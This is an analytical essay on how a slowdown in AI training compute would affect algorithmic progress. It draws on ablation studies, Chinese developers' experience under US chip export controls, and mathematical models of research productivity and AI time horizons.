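### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT avoided this problem by running their own experiments. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they took a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version (a method called ablation), and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same error. A better way of keeping the signals between layers at a steady size gave the largest gain, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better procedure for adjusting the weights reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order by a factor of 1.44. Most other changes saved less.

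The gains also overlapped. Bringing back four old components together should have raised the compute needed by a factor of 3.55, based on the separate tests, but the actual factor was 1.33. Old parts seem to work worse in a new design than in their original ones, which makes each replacement look more valuable than it was. Even with generous allowances for untested improvements, Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, while the 2024 estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the decade.

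Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at several scales. Their fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the transformer's lead over the LSTM by about 2.4. Extended to about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the curves give a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and data, which researchers worked out in 2022
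- 2.6-fold from all the other changes combined

The first two depend on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

These totals are very uncertain because the experiments stopped around 10^18 FLOP, and the final figure extends the curves by several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two slopes by a quarter can lower the total to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than tuning large LSTMs, which may exaggerate the transformer's lead. The evidence that the lead grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for how large it has become.

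Better data may matter as much as better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained the resulting models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well short of the 44-fold reduction expected from multiplying the separate gains.

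Patel and Han think their runs were too small to capture many of the gains from better designs, which mainly helped by making very large training runs possible. Data is a more promising source of progress during a compute slowdown, because filtering text well helps even small models. But filtering may help large models less, since they can make use of poorer text, and the gains from filtering the same web pages again are limited.

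### When scale stops growing

Suppose a new design starts with a tenfold advantage over an old one, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies this advantage by 2.4. Suppose also that researchers find small improvements that cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 each year at any scale. The table shows the total advantage over the old design if compute grows tenfold every two years, grows tenfold every four years, or stays flat.

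| | Tenfold every two years | Tenfold every four years | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| After 2 years | 35× | 22× | 14× |
| After 4 years | 119× | 50× | 21× |
| After 6 years | 413× | 111× | 30× |
| Average gain per year | 1.86× | 1.49× | 1.2× |

The researchers make the same discoveries in all three columns. Someone who saw only the first column would measure algorithmic progress of 1.86-fold a year and might expect it to continue after compute stopped growing. After six years, that forecast would be 14 times too high. The developer keeps its initial tenfold advantage, but it no longer grows by itself.

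The measured rate of improvement therefore also depends on which design is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design in which only a few parts of the model process each piece of text. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs. They assume that it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so it shows no yearly improvement against that baseline.

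Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months at a constant 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the gain at constant compute came from the switch to transformers. These estimates use an earlier version of the MIT results, which had higher totals. Forethought also cites studies that found a 7-fold to 20-fold gain from mixtures of experts, which grew with compute, so the dependence on scale may be stronger than these estimates suggest.

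Combining this with the 2025 capability scale gives a rough estimate of how fast capability would rise if compute stopped growing entirely. If algorithms contributed 0.3 units a year and that contribution fell by almost half, capability would rise by about 0.16 units a year, a little under a third of its recent pace. If compute growth only slowed, the pace would fall by less. The calculation mixes a measure of prediction error with a measure of capability, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

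Recent models give some reason to expect better, since a larger final training run probably cannot explain GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5. Much of the recent improvement has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. Nobody has measured well how these gains depend on scale. Forethought expects the dependence to be strong, because a model must sometimes succeed before there is anything to reward. But today's models already succeed sometimes, and a compute freeze would not change that.

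### How much compute discoveries needed

Discovering a method can take little compute, even if the method helps only at scale. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each from the paper that introduced it. The transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. At the H800 price calculated earlier, that compute would now cost about $90.

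About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. Nine needed almost no calculation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, although some of these had to be tested on many chips at once. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

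However, among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount required grew 2.53-fold a year, faster than chips got cheaper. On that trend, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. OpenAI's 2025 budget for research and development compute would buy about 4 × 10^27 FLOP at the H800 price, enough for 4,000 projects of that size a year. If the budget stayed flat and the trend continued, it would pay for only about 40 median projects a year by 2033. The trend might not continue, since researchers probably ran bigger experiments partly because they had more chips.

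Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, and often the later work that showed an innovation still helped in large models. That work can take a lot of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted by Epoch AI. The figures therefore understate how much compute the discoveries took, though researchers could have managed with less if they had needed to.

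### Whether people can replace experiments

If compute stopped growing, a developer could hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, and plan each experiment more carefully. How well that would work depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one input can replace another. A delivery firm needs one driver per van, so it doesn't use more vans per driver when vans get cheaper, and the elasticity is close to zero. A farm can harvest with many workers or a few machines, so it buys more machines when wages rise, and the elasticity is high. The elasticity is the percentage by which the ratio of the two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inputs are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below.

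Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this number for researchers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They got opposite answers depending on how they counted compute.

When Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in FLOP, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if the two were good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of frontier-size training runs the companies could afford for research. These runs had become more expensive relative to researchers, because frontier models grew faster than the price of compute fell, yet the companies did not switch from runs to people. This measure gave an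 elasticity of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for inputs that can't replace each other, such as drivers and vans.

Neither figure deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations. They also lacked figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second result badly wrong. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute. Calculating compute prices another way lowers the first result to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute mild complements.

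If the second version is right, a freeze might still do less damage than expected. The number of frontier-sized experiments researchers can run is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. If both stop growing, researchers can run as many full-sized tests each year as before. They would have to run fewer only if the company kept building bigger models with compute taken from research. Adding more researchers, human or AI, would not help much, though.

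### What small experiments can tell

The second version also accounts for researchers learning from smaller runs. If tests at a thousandth of the frontier scale gave reliable answers, the same compute would allow a thousand times as many experiments. The case for a healthy plateau depends largely on how often such small tests are reliable.

Some algorithmic gains clearly depend on compute. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that several improvements together reduced the compute needed for small models by up to 3.5-fold. Other methods made the smallest models worse and only matched the older methods as the models grew, so a researcher who tested them at one small size would have rejected them.

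Testing at several small sizes reduces this risk by showing whether a gain grows or shrinks as models get larger. The new design in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) gave savings of 1.13-fold to 1.29-fold at four scales, with no trend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares procedures for adjusting a model's weights and finds that some lose part of their advantage in larger models. Changing a single setting in one of them made it do better as models grew, and it saved about 40 per cent of the compute. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also reports changes that help more at larger scales.

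Researchers don't need a frontier-sized run to recognise a method that depends on scale. In the MIT experiments, Gundlach and colleagues used eight older chips for three days to show that the transformer's lead grows with scale. Their task was much easier because they already knew which design to test.

A shortage of compute would also change what researchers work on. Barnett expects them to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that suit smaller models, as Chinese developers short of chips have had reason to do. They would probably have plenty of improvements left to find for a while. Forethought suggests that each increase in scale makes new methods worthwhile and that researchers need time to explore them. Developers with less efficient methods could also catch up with the best, although this would not advance the frontier.

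This evidence makes a complete halt in algorithmic progress unlikely, but it gives less reason to expect progress to continue at the old rate. Small tests are good at finding modest improvements, but the largest known gain came from a design that became far more valuable as compute grew.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Researchers could test how far the gains depend on scale by extending the MIT comparison. They would collect the best designs, data and post-training methods from, say, 2020, 2023 and 2026, and train each set at budgets from 10^18 to 10^24 FLOP. If the newer methods cut the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, a freeze in compute would not reduce their value. If that factor grew with the budget, forecasters should expect slower progress once budgets stopped rising. A run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million at the H800 price, so a large developer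 could easily afford the whole series.

To find out how much compute researchers need, a developer would have to vary it on purpose. The developer could randomly give similar research teams different amounts of compute, vary the number of people separately, and after a year test every team's best ideas in the same large model. If teams with a tenth of the compute found almost as much, experiments would not be the main limit. If extra people helped only the teams with plenty of compute, people and compute would be complements. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to measure this. However, teams in one company would have to keep their ideas from each other, and a one-year trial would probably miss discoveries as rare as the transformer.

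## Developers working with restricted access to chips

For four years, US government restrictions have left Chinese AI companies with fewer and slower chips than their American rivals. This is a natural experiment, because an outside decision changed conditions for one group and not the other. If the Chinese companies kept up anyway, a shortage of compute might do less harm than the scaling laws suggest.

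### What the controls cover

The first US rules, in October 2022, required licences to sell China both the best AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A year after the first rules, the US restricted the H800 too. The controls have since expanded "in fits and starts", according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For example, the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system.

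Chinese companies could meanwhile rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 blocks much of this renting. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Nearly all the evidence so far therefore comes from a time when renting abroad was allowed.

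### How much less compute they have

About 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a Chinese total of about 2 million, when OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two higher estimates of 2.7 million, which includes chips rented from Western cloud companies, and 2.8 million.

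Chinese factories cannot fill the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia.

Figures for single companies are scarcer. In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but puts it at eight or ten to one for training. Four thousand Blackwells are equivalent to roughly 9,000 H100s, or about half a per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. DeepSeek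 also has Nvidia chips, so its total compute is higher than this.

The biggest unknown is rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is a ceiling on what could have been available, not a likely value, but it is more than the five leading American developers used together. Because rented compute is not known to within a factor of ten, these developers' progress can't show precisely how much restricted access to compute matters.

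### What the efficiency methods save

The largest saving comes from sparse mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or part of a word) through only a few of their many parts. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, but uses only 37 billion for any one token, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The earlier formula for training compute (6 × N × D), with only the active parameters counted and 14.8 trillion training tokens, gives:

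6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The same training would have taken 18 times as much compute with all 671 billion parameters active. By the same reasoning, Cunningham calculates a factor of 33 for LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan.

These ratios overstate the method's gain, because a model that used all its parameters would have performed better. At equal performance, the gain is probably closer to the 7-fold to 20-fold that Forethought cites. The method also needs a lot of memory, since the chips have to hold the idle parameters. Meituan trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and found that memory was the main bottleneck.

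Compressed attention memory reduces the chip memory a language model needs while it generates text. As the model writes, it stores information about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new one. In a long conversation this store can fill much of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent attention, shrinks the store by up to 93.3 per cent, so the same space can hold up to 15 times as much text. This makes it cheaper to serve users and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model spends most of its time generating answers, but it does little to reduce the calculation in pre-training.

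Moonshot, the Beijing start-up behind the Kimi models, went further by combining linear with ordinary attention in Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so text twice as long takes four times the work. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. According to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, Moonshot also credits K3's improvement to a new procedure for adjusting the weights and a new mixture-of-experts design.

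Low-precision training stores most numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory they occupy, and an H800 can multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The overall gain is less than twofold because some steps need more precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) therefore describes a mixture of formats.

With all these methods, DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which cost about $5.5 million (*Reasoning Beyond Limits*, 2025). That well-known figure leaves out the experiments behind the design, which usually cost far more than the final run.

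### The gap between open and closed models

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed, so analysts often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough measure of how far behind China is.

In 2023, open models were far behind closed ones. SemiAnalysis gives Meta's open Llama 2 a score of 39.9 on a set of four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o was released. Later figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute, and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* counts the days an open model took to reach a score that a closed model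 had already achieved.

| Date | What the tests cover | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 | AISI |
| September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
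| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General capability | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Raschka |

On general tests the gap has stayed at three or four months for more than a year, despite the difference in compute. But the size of the gap at any moment depends heavily on when each company releases a model. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at its launch in October, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026), presumably because American companies had released stronger ones.

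General tests may also make the models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of 4 to 6 months when the questions were public, but 8 to 10 months when they were private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not.

The gap between open and closed models doesn't depend only on compute. Amazon owns far more chips than Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, can rent. Yet by Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models, almost twice as far as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

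### What the Chinese developers say

*DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) reports that Liang told the investors China was 6 to 18 months behind the US, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent. Most of the tests show a smaller gap. The remarks come from the leaked transcript, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes them only as "widely attributed" to him. Liang also had a reason to stress compute, since he was asking for money to buy it.

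But DeepSeek's plans fit the remarks. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026) reports that Liang hoped to spend about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion) of new funding within six months, and that DeepSeek and Z.ai were both building gigawatt-scale data centres. The companies best known for efficiency evidently don't regard efficiency as a substitute for chips.

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers days after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the compute to serve them all (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). Chips used to serve customers are unavailable for research, so demand for a popular model can slow the development of its successor.

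The November rule may have a larger effect. Moonshot has been releasing a major model about every six months. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a summary of Reuters reporting, says insiders expect that interval to grow to a year or more if the company loses its foreign compute, which would delay Kimi K4 until mid-2027. Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, is also late. In the meantime, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, and says a new design makes it comparable to models three or four times as large.

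### Other explanations for keeping up

Chinese developers benefited from the work of richer ones. They could read published research, starting with Google's transformer, and train on the answers of stronger models, which is called distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that looked like distillation, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. Moonshot had denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation. According to 陳, one insider partly blames the delay to GLM-5.5 on "increasingly effective" American countermeasures. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

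佘 replies that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after the countermeasures and was still a clear improvement. This is a fair objection to the view that distillation explains everything, but it is weak evidence that Chinese developers can do without compute. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base model as K3 and received substantially more compute for reinforcement learning.

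Smuggling and renting chips also weakened the controls where they should have had the most effect. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive for the development of Kimi K3. LongCat is better evidence of what Chinese hardware alone can do. Its very large training run finished, but the model performs at about the level of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models.

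Chinese developers have shown what is possible with less compute than the leaders have, but the most important difference from a compute slowdown is that their compute kept growing fast. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. That is about seven times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used 19 months earlier, or 3.5-fold growth a year. This growth rate compares models from two companies and depends on a guess about how much data Moonshot used, but even half that rate would exceed the 1.5-fold growth that better chips alone would provide on a flat budget.

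### Following a leader that has stopped

A short lag can also make a follower look more efficient than it is. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability three- to sixfold a year, waiting three months cuts it by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.6. Kimi K3 seems to have used less than a quarter of the compute of the largest American runs, so either Moonshot's methods were unusually good, or it learned from the leaders, or the tests exaggerate how close it came. Probably all three are true to some extent. (The American models that K3 matched may also have used less compute than the largest runs.)

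The record supports part of the plateau prediction. Developers short of chips found methods that saved a lot of compute or memory, and richer companies can use those methods too. In a general slowdown, many more people would have a reason to look for more such methods.

The Chinese experience does not show how fast the whole field would move if the leaders stalled too. A company that stays three months behind the leaders improves at their pace while they keep improving. If they stopped, it would catch up three months later and have no stronger model to learn from. It would then have to choose its own direction and do the trial and error that the leaders had been doing with far more chips.

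## Mathematical models of an AI compute slowdown

No past case shows how fast AI would improve if compute growth slowed for all the leading developers at once. Mathematical models can show what would have to be true for progress to continue, but their results range from progress slowing in step with compute growth to progress speeding up on a fixed stock of chips. The models use similar rules for how research produces better algorithms, and differ mainly in which inputs to that research they include.

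### From compute growth to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues build their model from two equations. The first relates the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50 per cent time horizon, C is the compute used to train the model, and A is the efficiency of its algorithms. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes research:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β

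E is experiment compute. The exponent λ measures how much more researchers achieve with more compute, and β measures how much harder new improvements get to find as algorithms get better. Economists use the same rule for innovation in general.

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so compute that multiplies by 3.55 each year has a growth rate of ln 3.55, or 1.27. If 1 per cent more effective compute lengthens the horizon by γ per cent, then:

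growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if the top and bottom of the research equation grow equally fast, so that λ × (growth of E) equals β × (growth of A). If algorithms improve faster than that, ideas get harder to find faster than experiments multiply, and progress slows until the two match. This adjustment takes only months while compute grows as fast as it has recently. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at λ/β times the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, both grow at the same rate g, and:

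growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

The last step relies on history. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so in this model γ must have been constant. If γ stays constant, the growth of the horizon will remain proportional to the growth of compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. They take 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With compute growing 3.55 times a year, these figures give a doubling time of 7.4 months, close to the seven months METR measured. The match is partly luck, because 3.55 is Nesov's figure for growth in the speed of the largest training systems, while the model's input should be the growth of all research and development compute.

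### A worked example

Halving the logarithmic growth rate of compute lowers growth from 3.55 times a year to 1.88, the square root of 3.55. Nesov's slowdown is larger. If budgets stop rising and only price-performance improves, compute grows 1.4 times a year, a logarithmic rate of 0.34 instead of 1.27. That is about 3.8 times slower, so a seven-month doubling time for task length becomes about 26 months. Going from one-day tasks to 16-day tasks, which takes four doublings, would then take almost nine years instead of 28 months.

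The table also shows the result if the horizon doubles every four months before the slowdown, which is closer to the recent pace.

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, starting from 7 months | Doubling time, starting from 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3.55× | 7 months | 4 months |
| 2.5× | 10 months | 6 months |
| 1.55× | 20 months | 12 months |
| 1.4× | 26 months | 15 months |

If compute stopped growing altogether, the rule would give a long-run growth rate of zero. Progress would slow gradually, because researchers would still have their chips and would go on finding improvements. Suppose that β is 1 and that algorithms were becoming 3.5 times as efficient each year before the freeze. A fixed amount of experiment compute then adds the same absolute gain every year, so after four years algorithms are about 6 times as efficient as when the freeze began, compared with 150 times on the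 old trend.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues checked whether γ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses one set of algorithms, so A is fixed and only compute varies. If γ is constant, the horizon should rise with compute in a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families.

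Their 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude of compute. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from standard benchmarks. Once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation.

The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the biggest models with too little data for their size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same prediction error, which raised the R² to 0.949.

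The fit is good, but two families are a small sample, and some flattening remained. A curve that allows for this flattening fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. Under that curve, the slowdown is forecast to delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

A larger gap in the evidence is that the test covers only the first equation. It shows that more training compute lengthens the horizon at a fairly constant rate when algorithms stay the same. It does not test whether experiment compute determines how fast algorithms improve, the assumption that critics dispute.

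### The forecast and the latest horizons

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. They assumed that price-performance would keep improving as it had since 2018, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–30 rate. Under these assumptions, compute growth stays near the old trend until about 2028 and then slows. They forecast that models will complete one-month tasks at 50 per cent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the tasks models can complete at that reliability are shorter today, so more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slowdown.

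The horizon has since grown much faster than the old trend. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, and a doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to about 4 hours by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. The 95 per cent interval is very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but lies entirely above the trend.

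A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from a 12-hour horizon. AI systems would reach that length around May 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and around May 2028 if it doubled every seven. Both dates come before a slowdown beginning in 2028 would have had much effect. Under the mathematical model, most of the four-year delay to one-month tasks therefore disappears, but there would still be long delays for longer tasks and higher reliability.

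The faster growth is also a problem for the proportional rule. Under that rule, compute growth would have had to rise from 3.55 to about 9 times a year for the doubling time to fall from seven months to four, but the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing only about fivefold a year. Something else must have contributed. One candidate is reinforcement learning, which developers could increase very quickly from a small base. That would make part of the speed-up temporary. Another is that AI had started to speed up AI research, which the model's assumptions exclude.

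The quality of the measurements matters too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uneven scale that Fithian found is a more direct problem for a constant γ. Models crossed the range from 2 to 30 minutes with little real improvement, so any trend fitted through that range overstates how much compute lengthens the horizon elsewhere. This effect cannot explain the recent acceleration, which came at longer task lengths.

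Work inside companies may be much harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80 per cent reliability, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Closing a 33-fold gap requires about five doublings, which would take three years if the horizon doubled every seven months but 11 years if it doubled every 26 months. A compute slowdown would therefore cause a much longer delay if Naam's figures are the better guide to useful work.

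### A sudden tenfold cut

The formula A × C does not work for a fall in compute, because it implies that a tenfold cut would instantly reduce capability, even though the developer would still have its best model. Multiplying all past training compute by the latest algorithms instead is too optimistic, because a new method only helps the training that uses it.

A 2026 analysis avoids both errors by adding up effective compute as developers use it. It builds on the AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI might take over AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes three stages in which AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (choosing and interpreting experiments well), and finally improves itself without human researchers. Only some of the model's parameter values are based on data, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

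The analysis models a developer that loses 90 per cent of its compute for experiments, AI research agents and final training runs, and does not regain it. Progress becomes about 6 times slower (80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8) than if compute had stayed at its original level. The slowdown would be greater relative to continued compute growth.

Let Q be the effective compute a developer has accumulated, T the training compute it uses per year, and S the efficiency of its software. Then:

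growth rate of Q = T × S ÷ Q

When T falls tenfold, the growth rate immediately falls tenfold. It then recovers because S keeps improving while Q hardly grows, and it eventually matches the growth rate of S.

The size of the lasting slowdown follows from comparing two developers at the same capability, one with full compute and one whose compute has fallen by a factor k. Suppose that the second progresses N times more slowly. It has k times less compute per year but takes N times as long, so its software must be k/N times as efficient to reach the same Q. Software improves by nearly the same rule as before, with ζ (zeta) in place of λ:

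growth rate of S = constant × (experiment compute)^ζ ÷ S^β

The cut slows research directly by a factor of k^ζ. The need for better software slows it by a further (k/N)^β, because the easier improvements have already gone. The total slowdown is therefore:

N = k^ζ × (k/N)^β

Multiplying both sides by N^β and taking the root gives N = k^((ζ+β)/(1+β)).

The formula gives sensible results at its extremes. With no cut, k and N are both 1. If research effort is proportional to compute (ζ = 1), a tenfold cut makes progress ten times slower whatever β is. After surveying AI researchers, the AI Futures Model's creators settled on an estimate that ten times the experiment compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5, which makes ζ about 0.4. The table shows the effect of a tenfold cut with that value.

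| How fast ideas get harder to find (β) | Slowdown | Software efficiency needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no harder) | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| 0.42 | 3.8× | 2.6× |
| 1.7 | 6× | 1.7× |
| Extremely high | 10× | 1× |

The central estimate of 6 implies a β of about 1.7, which is hard to reconcile with the other model. Whitfill and colleagues use 0.95 for the ratio λ/β, while the equivalent ratio here is 0.4 ÷ 1.7, or 0.24. At that ratio, compute growing 3.55-fold a year would sustain algorithmic progress of only 1.35-fold a year, far below most measurements, unless research labour supplied the rest. A ratio of 0.95 would make β about 0.42 and the slowdown 3.8-fold, near the bottom of the 80 per cent interval. Most of that interval's width comes from uncertainty about the present rate of software progress.

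Even if research needed no experiment compute (ζ = 0), a tenfold cut in compute would make progress about 4.3 times slower with β at 1.7, because developers need training compute to turn better methods into better models. The analysis may underestimate the slowdown for a developer with less compute, because it treats all training as one continuous run. Some new designs require a developer to restart training from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the chips.

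Stopping compute growth does less harm at first than cutting compute, because developers keep what they have. With one of its creators' settings, the AI Futures Model projects that AI will automate all of a company's coding in 2030 if compute growth doesn't stop. If growth stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, which makes the wait from 2027 about four times as long. If growth stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, because a developer close to the milestone could reach it with the compute it already has.

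### AI researchers in place of scarce compute

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought have explored the possibility that AI progress could accelerate even if compute stayed fixed. Better AI systems would do more research, which would produce still better AI systems. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divides this loop into three links: how much research labour a more capable AI adds, how much that labour increases total research effort, and how much capability the extra effort produces. A compute shortage would weaken the second link if researchers had plenty of ideas but not enough chips to test them.

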